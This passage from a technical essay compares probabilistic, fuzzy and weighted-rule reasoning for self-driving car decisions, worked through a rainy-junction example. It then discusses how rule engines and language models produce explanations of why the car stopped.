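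At the rainy junction, the derivatives of $P(\text{stop})$ are 0.42 for the red light, 0.42 for the pedestrian and 0.36 for the obstacle. If the correct action was to stop, training raises all three scores by similar amounts, because the label doesn't show which hazard was real. If it was to go, training lowers all three. Over thousands of frames with different combinations of hazards, the network is meant to learn to tell the hazards apart.

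The method predicts actions reasonably well. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports that DeepProbLog, trained only on the action labels in BDD-OIA, had an F1 score of 71.4% for actions. The score was 64.8% when the researchers trained the perception network on the dataset's 21 reasons, froze it, and used the logic only to derive the actions. The predicates were less accurate with action labels alone, because the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, a set of predicates that yields the right actions but whose meanings don't match their names.

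### Fuzzy logic on the same scores

Fuzzy logic also calculates with numbers from 0 to 1, but they are degrees of truth and not probabilities. Its traditional use is for vague statements such as "this person is tall". Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare many ways of calculating "and", "or" and "if". Three common versions of "or" give very different results at the junction, with "go" taken as "not stop":

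| Version | $a$ or $b$ | Stop | Go | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\max(a, b)$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | goes |
| Product | $a + b - ab$ | 0.748 | 0.252 | stops |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(a + b, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | stops |

With the maximum, additional warnings add nothing to the strongest one, a weakness that probabilistic logic is meant to fix. The Łukasiewicz sum has the opposite fault, because ten predicates with scores of 0.10 each would make "stop" completely true.

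The product version matches the probabilistic answer here only because each predicate occurs once in the rule. If an engineer wrote "red light or red light", the product version would give 0.64 for a score of 0.40, although the statement means the same as "red light". Probabilistic logic would still give 0.40, because it adds up the probabilities of the worlds that satisfy the rule, and the repetition does not change which worlds those are.

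The versions also train the network differently. When the scores differ, the maximum has a derivative of zero with respect to all but the highest, so training corrects only the highest-scoring predicate. The Łukasiewicz sum at the junction is 1.10 before it is capped, so small changes to the scores have no effect and the network learns nothing from the frame, even if stopping was a mistake. In experiments on image recognition with few labels, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen got the largest improvements from unusual combinations of operators that no longer obey the normal laws of logic. An engineer may therefore have to compromise between good training and dependable reasoning.

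If nothing is known about how the three hazards are related, the probability that at least one is present can be anything from the maximum score to the capped sum, here from 0.40 to 1. The figure of 0.748 depends on assuming that the hazards are independent.

### What independence assumes

Suppose that a pedestrian is on the crossing exactly when the light is red. The two predicates then amount to a single warning with a probability of 0.40, and $P(\text{stop})$ falls to $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. More generally, if $q$ is the probability that both are true, and the obstacle is independent of them,

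$$P(\text{stop}) = 0.86 - 0.7q.$$

If the two are independent, $q = 0.16$ and $P(\text{stop}) = 0.748$. If they never occur together, $q = 0$ and $P(\text{stop}) = 0.86$. Since pedestrians tend to cross when cars have a red light, the true value of $P(\text{stop})$ is probably between 0.58 and 0.748.

The independence assumption is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to what remains uncertain after the network has processed the image. In daylight the camera shows both the traffic light and the crossing clearly, so the correlation between red lights and pedestrians makes no difference. The correlation matters in heavy rain or when a lorry blocks the view, because learning that the light is red would make a pedestrian more likely, and separate scores cannot represent this.

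*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that the assumption also distorts training. In its example, a network learns from the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. With independent scores $r$ and $g$, the probability of obeying the rule is $1 - rg$, which reaches 1 only if one of the scores is exactly 0. Training therefore pushes the network to be certain that a particular light is off, even when the image gives no reason to choose. The network cannot represent "one of them is on, but it is unclear which", because scores of 0.5 each would put a probability of 0.25 on the impossible case of both being on.

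Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that this bias arises because the 2024 analysis trains only on examples that obey the rule, whereas the original method also uses examples that break it. They rebuilt the traffic light from pairs of handwritten digits, with a 1 for a lit lamp and a 0 for an unlit one, and trained DeepProbLog on both kinds of example. The bias did not appear. They also trained a network without the independence assumption, using one softmax over the four combinations of lamps. It put most of its probability on a single permitted combination, whatever the image showed. So removing the assumption is not enough to make a network represent its uncertainty.

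The reply is persuasive for the stop rule, because driving data contain frames labeled "go" as well as "stop". But van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the lamp experiment was too easy, because its labels left only one sensible reading of the digits. They trained networks to judge whether two digits, each 0 or 1, were different. All 20 networks learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The labels cannot show which reading is right, so a network should give each one a probability of 0.5. A network that scores the digits independently cannot do this and still answer correctly.

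The same problem can arise at a crossing, where a network's input may show that a car has to stop but not whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network gives each reason an independent score of 0.5, the probability that there is a reason to stop is only 0.75. That probability reaches 1 only if one of the scores is 1, and the engine would then report a reason without good evidence for it.

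Programmers can represent the connection in ProbLog by adding a helper fact. For example, they could give "it is the pedestrians' turn" a probability of 0.40 and write rules that make both the red light and the pedestrian follow from it. The basic facts are still independent, but the two predicates now occur together, and $P(\text{stop})$ has the correct value of 0.58. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that this works, but point out that people rarely do it in practice.

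Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues also built a system that learns such connections, described in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025). It starts with all the predicates hidden, and a network fills them in gradually, taking into account those already filled in. On BDD-OIA, the calibration error of the predicates was 0.19, compared with 0.39 for DeepProbLog. The F1 score for actions was 61.7%, slightly below DeepProbLog's 63.7% in the same experiments. The independence assumption therefore seems to harm the predicates, and any explanation based on them, more than the choice of action.

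### The most probable action and the cheapest one

DeepProbLog returns the action with the highest probability. This treats all mistakes as equally bad, although hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. The standard remedy in decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose wrongly going has a loss of 100 and wrongly stopping has a loss of 1. At the rainy junction, the expected loss is $0.748 \times 100 = 74.8$ for going and $0.252 \times 1 = 0.252$ for stopping.

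Both methods stop the car there, but in other scenes they disagree:

| Scene | Scores (red light, pedestrian, obstacle) | P(stop) | Cost of going | Cost of stopping | Most probable | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.748 | 74.8 | 0.25 | Stop | Stop |
| Light rain | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.424 | 42.4 | 0.58 | Go | Stop |
| Daylight, green light | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.097 | 9.7 | 0.90 | Go | Stop |

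In light rain, stopping has the lowest expected cost and is clearly the better action, since few people would want a car to drive on with a 42% chance that it ought to stop. The result in daylight is more awkward, because the car still stops at a green light with an empty road ahead, even though all three scores are low. With these costs, it may go only if $P(\text{stop})$ is below $1/101$, or about 0.0099, which would require each of the three scores to be around 0.003.

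An engineer could lower the cost ratio, but that means accepting more collisions. Adding an intermediate action, such as slowing down until more frames arrive, would often be more sensible. The perception network would also have to reliably distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is hard to check because the hazards are so rare.

Because failing to stop is so much worse than stopping needlessly, the dispute over independence rarely affects the action. The car stops at the rainy junction whether $P(\text{stop})$ is 0.748, 0.58 or 0.40. Independence matters when the probability is near the limit above which the car stops. For example, three independent warnings with a probability of 0.005 each give a combined probability of about 0.015, so the car stops, but if the warnings always occur together, the combined probability is 0.005 and the car goes.

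### Weighted rules: SafeAuto

In DeepProbLog the perception is uncertain and the rules are strict. A Markov logic network puts uncertainty into the rules by giving each one a weight. A world may break a rule, but this makes it less probable, and more so if the rule has a large weight. For a world $X$,

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_f w_f\, n_f(X)\Bigr),$$

where $w_f$ is the weight of rule $f$, $n_f(X)$ is the number of cases in which the world satisfies it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

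*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network to check the actions that a language model proposes. In an example with invented weights, the rule "if the light is red, do not accelerate" has a weight of 3, and the rule "if the language model proposes accelerating, accelerate" has a weight of 1. If the light is red and the model proposes accelerating, braking satisfies only the first rule and accelerating satisfies only the second, so the probability of braking is $e^3/(e^3 + e^1) \approx 0.88$. Because braking is more probable, the system rejects the proposed action and prompts the model again with braking as the new action.

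If the detector misses the red light, the red-light rule's condition is false, so both actions satisfy the rule. The proposal then determines the result, and accelerating has a probability of about 0.73. SafeAuto's detector passes the rules only a 1 or a 0 for whether it found a red light. The rules never receive a score such as 0.40, so the system discards weak detections just as a threshold does. Its probabilities reflect how far to trust each rule, not the detector's confidence.

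Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the California Driver Handbook into logical rules, and learned the rules' weights from recorded and simulated driving. For BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with descriptions of what the car does and why, they used 35 rules. Some were traffic rules, some favoured continuing what the car was already doing, and some favoured the language model's proposal. The traffic rule with the highest weight applies at red lights and forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding. It does not require stopping, so a car that kept its speed would comply.

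They also tested the system on DriveLM, which has multiple-choice questions about speed and steering. Besides the rules, SafeAuto has a training method that improves its numerical predictions and a retrieval system that shows the language model similar scenes from past driving. Adding the parts one by one gave these results:

| Version | BDD-X: correct actions | BDD-X: rule violations | DriveLM: correct actions | DriveLM: rule violations |
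|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.75% | 11.64% | 60.58% | 1.03% |
| With numerical training | 61.94% | 8.44% | 63.21% | 1.46% |
| With retrieval as well | 91.00% | 5.90% | 74.01% | 1.03% |
| With the weighted rules as well | 92.18% | 4.50% | 74.60% | 0.75% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from retrieval. The rules add about one percentage point on BDD-X and half a point on DriveLM, although they add 3.65 points on DriveLM when retrieval is not used. The rules are meant to reduce violations, and they do so by about a quarter on both datasets. On BDD-X, 4.5% of actions still broke a rule. This can happen because other rules can outweigh a traffic rule and the language model writes the final answer.

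The predicates were more useful than the rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detected signs, lights and recent movements from the retrieval system, accuracy on BDD-X fell from 91.00% to 59.91%, slightly below that of the language model alone. The rules also depended heavily on the model's proposals. Without them, the Markov logic network chose the correct action only 49.88% of the time. Traffic rules mostly forbid actions, and a red light doesn't determine whether a car should turn left at the next junction.

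### Learned weights on action rules: NUDGE

An earlier system, NUDGE, combined perception scores and rule weights in one calculation. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for computer games and did not test it on driving. The system converts the screen into facts with probabilities, such as "the enemy is close". It then searches for rules that lead to the same actions as a trained neural network, and adjusts their weights by trial and error in the game.

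Several rules can support one action for different reasons. In one game, the player may go right to reach a key or to reach a door. NUDGE combines the values $v_i$ of the rules for an action with a soft maximum,

$$\gamma \log \sum_i \exp(v_i/\gamma),$$

and a softmax over the results gives the probability of each action. The smaller $\gamma$ is, the closer this comes to the ordinary maximum. If three stop rules had the values 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, the result would be 0.49 with $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.41 with $\gamma = 0.01$. Weak warnings therefore add up only a little, and how much depends on a setting that has nothing to do with how likely the hazards are.

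The learned weights made a large difference. In a game about opening chests with matching keys, NUDGE scored 5.66 on average. With the same rules but every weight fixed at 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play. The rules were also easy to change. In another game, the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. When the researchers made colour matter instead of size, they replaced one predicate in the rules, and NUDGE scored 3.26 without retraining, compared with −0.37 for a neural network. This kind of edit would be useful when a traffic law changes, but the games had only a handful of objects and supplied their positions directly, so perception was hardly a problem.

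### The cost of summing over worlds

Each additional predicate doubles the number of worlds, so BDD-OIA's 21 labels give about two million. There is no known efficient way to add up the worlds' probabilities in the general case. Wei and AbdAlmageed point out that researchers rarely apply systems like DeepProbLog to real-time planning in complex three-dimensional scenes.

Compiling the rules in advance avoids much of this computation. Kimmig and colleagues report that their diagrams can handle tens of thousands of proofs, where a proof is a set of facts sufficient to reach the conclusion. In a car with a fixed rulebook, the engine could compile the diagram once and repeat only the arithmetic for each frame, which for the stop rule is a few multiplications. A system that writes new rules for every frame would have to compile a new diagram each time, and some sets of rules produce diagrams too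 large to use.

The engine does not always need the exact probability. One of Kimmig and colleagues' algorithms keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability as it searches for proofs. At the rainy junction, the red light alone makes $P(\text{stop})$ at least 0.40. With penalties of 100 and 1, that is enough for the car to brake before the engine has considered the pedestrian.

Another option is sampling, which the system in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* uses to draw possible worlds, apply the rules to each, and return the most common result. It found the shortest path on 97.4% of map images with 900 squares, compared with 93.7% for the best competing method, even though these maps have too many possible terrain combinations to list. But sampling is poor at detecting rare dangers. More than a third of the time, a set of 100 sampled worlds will not include a hazard with a probability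 of 0.01, and when some mistakes do more harm than others, that hazard may be the one that should determine the action.

### Scores that are not probabilities

All of these calculations assume the scores are accurate. Suppose each score at the junction could be off by 0.20, which was the average calibration error of one detector even in clear weather. If all three are too high by that much, the true value of $P(\text{stop})$ is 0.42, and if all three are too low, it is 0.92. Small errors also accumulate. If a network gives 0.01 to each of 21 independent hazards that are never present, the engine will calculate a 19% chance of having to stop.

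An engine with a threshold of 0.5 treats an absent hazard the same way whether it scores 0.01 or 0.10, while an engine that compares expected costs would react to both scores.

Training through the logic can make calibration worse, because it rewards the network for correct actions rather than accurate probabilities. This may be why DeepProbLog's predicates had a calibration error of 0.39 on BDD-OIA. In the same experiments, BEARS, which averages several differently trained copies of the network, reduced the error to 0.16, but the F1 score for actions fell from 63.7% to 60.8%. This could be a good trade for a car that weighs the consequences of its actions, since it needs accurate probabilities more than the highest number of correct guesses.

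Engineers can also include the system's unreliability in the program. *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) describes an agent that follows rules such as traffic laws, written in probabilistic logic, and uses a neural network to estimate how much the agent should doubt its own abilities. A car built this way could drive more cautiously in rain, but the estimate of doubt would also have to be calibrated.

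### Decisions without a deciding rule

When a car with written rules brakes, an engineer can point to the rule that had priority. At the rainy junction, however, a probabilistic engine stops because the probabilities of seven worlds add up to 0.748. The two most likely proofs of "stop", the red light and the pedestrian, each have a probability of 0.40, little more than half of that total.

Sometimes one proof accounts for nearly all of a conclusion's probability. Kimmig and colleagues give the example of two points in a network, joined by a direct link with a probability of 0.9 and a detour with a probability of 0.4. The probability of a connection is 0.94, so it would be fair to give the direct link as the reason. The same would be true of a daylight junction where the red light scores 0.96. But single reasons become misleading in the scenes for which people want probabilistic logic.

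Supporters can answer that the engine records every number it used, so it can report how much each predicate mattered. Delfosse and colleagues did this for NUDGE by calculating how strongly the chosen action depended on each fact. In one scene the player went right, and the two most influential facts were that the player had no key and that the key was on the right. At the rainy junction, the same method gives 0.42, 0.42 and 0.36, which are accurate but too close together to identify one main reason. An engineer also has less to repair. If the road turns out to have been clear, there may be no faulty rule, and each of the three scores may have been reasonable given how little the camera could see.

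## How explanation text is put together from the rules

A passenger can do little with rule names and scores, so the engine has to turn them into a sentence. In most rule-based systems, the sentence comes from text an engineer stored in advance. The practice grew out of the first expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) recounts that these systems explained a decision by showing the rules that had led to it. Users could follow each step, but learned little about the system's overall goals or its approach to the problem.

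An engineer can store a driving rule as a record with four parts:

| Condition | Action | Priority | Explanation field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is on the crossing at distance D | Stop | 4 | "a pedestrian is on the crossing D metres ahead" |
| The traffic light is red | Stop | 3 | "the traffic light is red" |
| An object O blocks the lane at distance D | Stop | 2 | "a O is in the lane D metres ahead" |
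| The traffic light is green | Go | 1 | "the traffic light is green" |

The letters are placeholders, which the engine fills in for each scene. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) describes xclingo, a tool that works in much this way. The programmer adds a line above a rule, such as `%!trace_rule {"The relay is not working at %",J}`, and the tool replaces the percent sign inside the quotation marks with the value of J, here a time. An ordinary solver treats the line as a comment, so the text cannot change what the program concludes, but it can also misdescribe the rule below it.

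### From fired rules to a sentence

Suppose the light is green, a pedestrian is on the crossing 14 metres ahead, and a cardboard box lies in the lane 20 metres ahead. The engine puts the explanation together as follows:

1. It collects the rules that fired, with the values they used. A solver normally returns only its conclusions, so it needs some way of recording this. *Towards Generating Explanations for ASP-Based Link Analysis using Declarative Program Transformations* (2019) describes a method that extends the program so that its output also lists the rules that fired. For example, `rule_fired(7,1,3)` means that rule 7 fired with the values 1 and 3. At this junction, the pedestrian, object and green-light rules fired.
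2. It drops the rules that others overruled. The green-light rule calls for "go" and loses to the pedestrian rule.
3. It orders the remaining rules by priority, which puts the pedestrian before the box.
4. It fills in the objects and distances.
5. It joins the fields: "Stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing 14 metres ahead and a box is in the lane 20 metres ahead."

The "and" in this sentence is ambiguous. Either hazard would have been enough to stop the car, but a passenger might think both were needed and expect the car to move off once the pedestrian has gone. Cabalar and colleagues' tool prints alternative causes as separate explanations, and puts causes that work only in combination side by side in the same explanation. A car could make the same distinction in words by adding a second sentence: "There is also a box in the lane."

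When a decision depends on a chain of rules, the engineer also has to choose how much of the chain to print. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) describes an explainer that can print either the whole chain or only the last rule and its facts. In the paper's example, a program refuses a loan because the applicant's debt payments are too large a share of income. The full version shows how the program calculated the ratio of 0.4 from monthly payments of $2,000 and an income of $5,000. The one-sentence version says only that the applicant is a person and that the ratio is 0.4. The first condition is true of every applicant, and the explanation omits the limit of 0.35, which is the number the applicant most needs. The explainer is mainly for engineers looking for faults in rules, and they would want the full chain because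 the mistake may be in an earlier step.

### The sentences people use

People explain driving in short sentences that follow a few patterns. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,392 explanations from the BDD-X driving videos. Crowd workers wrote these explanations from a driving instructor's point of view, using 13.8 words on average. GPT models sorted the explanations into 32 driving contexts, such as obeying traffic signals or responding to pedestrians, and a grammar parser identified recurring sentence structures.

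Most explanations name the car, then what it does, then optionally an object or direction and a cause:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Car, movement, direction, place, cause | The car turns left at the intersection because the light is green |
| Car, stopping, place | The car stops at the red light |
| Car, state, cause | The car is waiting for pedestrians to cross |
| Car, action, cause | The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross |

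Explanations of planned manoeuvres, such as overtaking, tend to have more phrases than those of sudden avoidance, which are usually a single short clause. Some contexts were hard to tell apart. The models' labels matched those of two human experts in 91% of the cases on which the experts agreed, but matched the final label in only 60% of the cases that the experts had to settle by discussion.

Zadeh and colleagues conclude that an explanation system can choose from a small set of templates and fill in the details, which should help anyone writing explanation fields. However, the crowd workers watched recordings of other people's driving and could only infer why the driver acted. Their sentences therefore show how people phrase a plausible reason but don't show how to find the real one. All the data are in English and from the United States, and Zadeh and colleagues have not yet tested the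 templates on passengers.

### Justification trees

A stored sentence works well when one rule leads straight to the action, but it is less informative when the action also depends on exceptions that did not apply. For these cases, s(CASP), the solver behind AUTO-DISCERN, can print the whole proof in English, as Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*.

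The engineer attaches a template to each predicate instead of each rule. In one example, the template for `opera(D)` is "Bob goes to the opera on @(D:day)", and the solver replaces the marker with the day. The solver prints each step of the proof using these templates, replacing the rule's arrow with "because" and its commas with "and". With "if" in place of "because", the same templates turn the program itself into English, so an expert in traffic law could check the rulebook without learning to program.

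Explaining why an exception did not apply requires a proof that something fails to hold. For this purpose, s(CASP) automatically derives a second set of rules, the dual rules. Take the earlier rule that a car stops for a waiting pedestrian unless there is evidence that the pedestrian is staying put. Its dual has two rules:

$$\textit{not}\ \text{stop} \leftarrow \textit{not}\ \text{pedestrian waiting}$$

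$$\textit{not}\ \text{stop} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian waiting},\ \text{pedestrian staying put}$$

If the car drives past someone at the kerb, the second rule supplies the explanation.

With suitable templates (invented here), the proof for a left lane change in Kothawade and colleagues' rulebook might look like this:

```
the car changes to the left lane, because
    there is a reason to move left, because
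        a fallen branch is in the lane 30 metres ahead, and
    there is no evidence that the move is unsafe, because
        the left lane is clear, because
            there is no evidence that a vehicle is in the left lane.
```

The last line is the most useful after an accident. It is accurate even if the camera missed a motorcycle, and an engineer reading it would know to check the perception network. By default, s(CASP) prints "there is no evidence that" when it cannot derive a statement, and "it is not the case that" when the program explicitly makes the statement false. Engineers can replace these phrases. In Arias and colleagues' opera example, "there is no evidence that" Bob is at home becomes "Bob does not stay at home". That is harmless in a puzzle, but a similar change to the tree above would produce "the left lane is empty", which the engine has no grounds for.

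Arias and colleagues compared s(CASP) with xclingo on a program that recommends treatments for heart failure. The s(CASP) tree showed the evidence for a drug, including a measurement of the patient's heart function, and the absence of evidence against it, such as a pregnancy. The xclingo explanation contained only the evidence in favour. Cabalar and colleagues deliberately left negated conditions out of xclingo's explanations, because a full explanation of why a lamp stayed off would have to list every action that could have turned it on. For a car, this omission can be serious. A rule from Kothawade and colleagues allows a right turn if the light is green and nothing is in the car's predicted path. If the programmer wrote the second condition with *not*, xclingo would mention only the green light, although investigators of a collision would also need to know about the path.

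Printing the justification trees made s(CASP) at most 15% slower on a question that took 340 milliseconds without them. The reasoning itself took longer for a simulated drone described in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026). The drone's engine produces a justification tree for every action and needed about 1.3 seconds of reasoning each time. This was acceptable because each action took around eight seconds or more, but Kimbrell and colleagues say it may be too slow for reacting to fast-moving vehicles.

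The drone's engine normally picks a legal action that a rule suggests as a step towards the goal. If no rule suggests an action, the engine picks any legal one. The proof is then still complete, but it only shows why the action was allowed and doesn't give its purpose.

A tree can also leave out valid reasons. In another medical example, two facts each ruled out laser surgery for a patient, but s(CASP) printed only one of them, the patient's lack of money, because one proof was enough. At a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing, a similar program might mention only the light or only the pedestrian, depending on which rule it tried first.

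### Choosing among probable reasons

With uncertain predicates, the engine has no proof that it can simply print. At the junction in the rain, the possible worlds with at least one hazard had a total probability of 0.748, so the car stopped. To rank the reasons, the engine can calculate how likely each hazard is, given that stopping is the right action:

$$P(\text{red light} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{0.40}{0.748} \approx 0.535.$$

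The pedestrian also gets 0.535, so the two best reasons tie. The obstacle gets 0.401. The three values add up to more than 1 because hazards can occur together.

It would be a mistake to tell the passenger that the light is probably red. The figure of 0.535 assumes that there really is a reason to stop, and the car's braking is no evidence of that, since the engine brakes whenever it receives these scores. The probability that the light is red is still 0.40. The possible explanations differ greatly in how likely they are to be true:

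| Reason given for stopping | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| The light is red | 0.40 |
| The light is red and a pedestrian is on the crossing | 0.16 |
| The light is red, a pedestrian is on the crossing and an obstacle is in the lane | 0.048 |
| The light is red or a pedestrian is on the crossing | 0.64 |
| At least one of the three hazards is present | 0.748 |

**Printing the best proof** gives the shortest sentence. Zadeh and colleagues recommend naming only the main cause when time is short, because a list takes more effort to understand. Here there is no main cause, so the engine would have to break the tie arbitrarily. If the pedestrian's score then rose from 0.40 to 0.41 in the next frame, the explanation could change from the light to the pedestrian although the scene had barely changed.

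Printing every contributing rule covers the whole calculation, because all three hazards raised the probability of having to stop. But a passenger who takes the joined fields as a description of the road will be misled roughly 19 times out of 20.

**Stating the uncertainty** avoids both problems, as in "Stopping because the light may be red or someone may be on the crossing." At 14 words, this is about as long as the average explanation in BDD-X. It leaves out the obstacle, which could go in the log with the three scores. The engineer must write a second version of each field and decide when to use it, for example "is" above 0.9, "may be" from 0.35 to 0.9, and no mention below that. These limits are also thresholds, but they affect only the wording, so a badly chosen one cannot make the car drive on. They require calibrated scores. For a passenger this seems the best of the three options,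 although it does not show whether the car would have stopped without the red light, which takes a separate test.

Another approach is to work backwards from the result and keep only the inputs that were high enough to produce it. *Neural Reasoning Networks* (Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks whose units each calculate a weighted "and" or "or". Each input unit stores a description in words. For each input to a unit, the algorithm calculates the value that input would need, given the other inputs, for the unit to produce its actual output. It keeps the inputs that reach this value, removes redundant conditions, and joins the rest into one list.

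At the rainy junction, an "or" unit with equal weights of 1 would add up the three scores and cap the total at 1. The red light and the pedestrian would each need a score of at least 0.30 to bring the total to 1, and the obstacle would need 0.20. All three scores meet these minimums, so the explanation would list all three with their minimum scores. This would describe the calculation accurately but be of little use to a passenger. On 22 tabular datasets, the explanations averaged 14.8 conditions. Carrow and colleagues did not test them on users, and do not yet know whether the method would work on images.

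Sometimes none of the rules contains the deciding factor. When the penalty for wrongly driving on was 100 times the penalty for wrongly stopping, the engine also stopped in daylight at a green light, where the probability of any hazard was only 0.097. Every explanation field it could print there would very likely be false. The car stopped because, with those penalties, that probability was too high. The penalties are part of how the system weighs its goals, which Čyras and colleagues found missing from the first expert systems' explanations. An engineer would have to write a separate explanation field for the comparison of penalties.

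### Misleading text from a sound engine

The stored text can mislead even if the engine applies every rule correctly. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, the car at the rainy junction follows its default rule and drives on. If that rule's explanation field is "the road is clear", the passenger reads a statement with a probability of 0.252. "No hazard detected" would be accurate.

An engineer can also write a field that includes details the rule's condition doesn't check. If the condition is that a person is on the crossing and the field is "waiting for a pedestrian to cross", the engine will print this even if the person is a worker repainting the stripes. Generating the text from the condition prevents this, but the result may be hard to read. *Explainable Machine Larning for liver transplantation* (2021) converts a learned decision tree into rules with xclingo labels. One label is "rec_afp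 <= 1.84", which matches the test exactly but means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the variable names.

If the engine fails to drop an overruled rule from the explanation, the result is sometimes absurd enough to notice, as in "Stopping because the light is green and a pedestrian is on the crossing." Other errors sound sensible. A car might stop at a red light while someone stands at the kerb and shows no intention of crossing. The exception has cancelled the pedestrian rule, but if the rule's text remains, the passenger reads "Stopping because a pedestrian is waiting and the light is red." The passenger wouldn't suspect that the first reason is wrong, and an engineer reading the log might try to repair a rule that had no effect.

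Editing rules causes similar problems. Delfosse and colleagues adapted their fish game by replacing one predicate, so that colour mattered instead of size. If the edited rule had kept an explanation field that read "the other fish is smaller", the program would have played correctly and given the wrong reason every time. Placeholders help with numbers, because a distance that the engine fills in cannot go out of date, but they don't help when the condition itself changes.

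Attaching text to predicates usually works better than attaching it to rules. Cabalar and colleagues found that writing a label for every rule soon made programs longer, more repetitive and harder to maintain. Their tool therefore also lets programmers attach a label to a conclusion, whichever rule produced it, and keep the labels in a separate file, with versions for different languages or users. In s(CASP), editing a rule changes the proof, so the printed explanation changes too. The order of predicate templates matters because s(CASP) uses the first one that fits. In Arias and colleagues' medical program, the general template "the patient is @(E)" comes after a specific one for pregnancy. If the order were reversed, s(CASP) would print "the patient is pregnancy".

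### Language models as rewriters

Sentences made by joining explanation fields sound stiff. A language model could turn the engine's record into more natural text and adapt it to what the passenger asks. But unlike a template, which can insert only objects that are in the record, a language model can also mention a cyclist who is not there.

The system in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* limits this risk by making the model cite its evidence. It first merges the detections from the car's cameras, lidar and radar into one scene record, in which every object has an identifier. The language model lists the risks, then drafts an action and an explanation, citing at least one identifier for every factual claim. When prompted again, the model checks the draft against the record and revises whatever failed. If the draft still fails after a fixed number of rounds, the system halves its stated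 confidence and marks the output as unverified.

On questions about scenes from nuScenes, 93.2% of the outputs were consistent with the scene record, and the rate of mentions of nonexistent objects was 7.4%. On similar questions about scenes from Waymo's driving data, the figures were 91.4% and 8.6%. Removing parts of the system gave these averages over the two sets:

| Version | Consistent with the record | Mentions of nonexistent objects |
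|---|---|---|
| Unmerged detections, no staged reasoning | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| Merged record, no staged reasoning | 77.7% | 18.6% |
| Unmerged detections, staged reasoning | 79.8% | 16.9% |
| Full system without the final check | 87.3% | 10.7% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The merged record and the staged reasoning helped by similar amounts, and the system needed both to exceed 80% consistency. The last stage, in which the model checks its own draft, accounted for five points. Fluent explanations were not reliably accurate. On the nuScenes questions, a competing system modelled on DriveGPT4, a language model for driving, produced explanations closer in wording to the reference answers, but only 76.1% of its outputs were consistent with the record.

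These results do not transfer directly to a language model that only rewrites text, because here the model also recommended the action. They also measure whether an explanation matches the scene record, not whether it gives the actual reason for the action. A model could score well by citing a real pedestrian with the correct identifier even if the car had stopped for the traffic light.

A citation also cannot make up for a gap in the record. In one night scene, the researchers asked what the car should do about a bicycle overtaking on the right. The system modelled on DriveGPT4 treated the bicycle as real. The citing system correctly answered that the record contained no bicycle, but then advised against avoiding a "non-existent target". It would have given the same advice about a real bicycle that the sensors had missed. An s(CASP) tree with its default wording would have stated only that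 "there is no evidence that" a bicycle was present.

A rewriter for a rule engine could have a stricter check, because the engine's record lists the rules that fired as well as the objects in the scene. The model could tag each reason with a rule number, and an ordinary program could reject any sentence whose tag is not on the list. The car would show the joined fields instead. The program could not tell whether the words next to a tag match the rule, so someone would still have to compare samples of the rewritten text with the original fields.

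## The view that learned concepts should decide

Supporters of learned concepts think that driving is too varied for any set of rules to cover. They would let a network learn from recorded driving how the things in a scene affect the driving action. But they would require the network to express what it finds as concepts such as "close to cyclist", so that an engineer can see what the decision was based on.

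The list of concepts may be short. Xu and colleagues argue that drivers ignore most of what they see, including parked cars and people on the pavement, and respond to a few objects that could create a hazard. Each of these objects has its own explanation, so a short list covers most decisions, and engineers can add to it when something unforeseen turns up, such as a broken tree limb on the road. Xu and colleagues accept that, in principle, an intermediate step can only lose information, while an end-to-end network can use everything in the image.

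Some systems output concepts alongside the action, while others compute the action from the concepts. The explanations can look identical on a passenger's screen, but they support very different claims about why the car stopped.

### Explanations alongside the action

The network that Xu and colleagues built for BDD-OIA, the dataset with 4 actions and 21 reasons, outputs actions and reasons together. An object detector proposes objects in the image. One branch of the network summarizes the whole scene, while a selector estimates how likely each object is to affect the action and keeps the top ten. From these shared features, the last layers calculate 4 action scores and 21 explanation scores. Training minimizes a joint loss,

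$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_E,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_A$ adds up the errors on the actions, $\mathcal{L}_E$ adds up the errors on the explanations, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 had these effects on the F1 scores:

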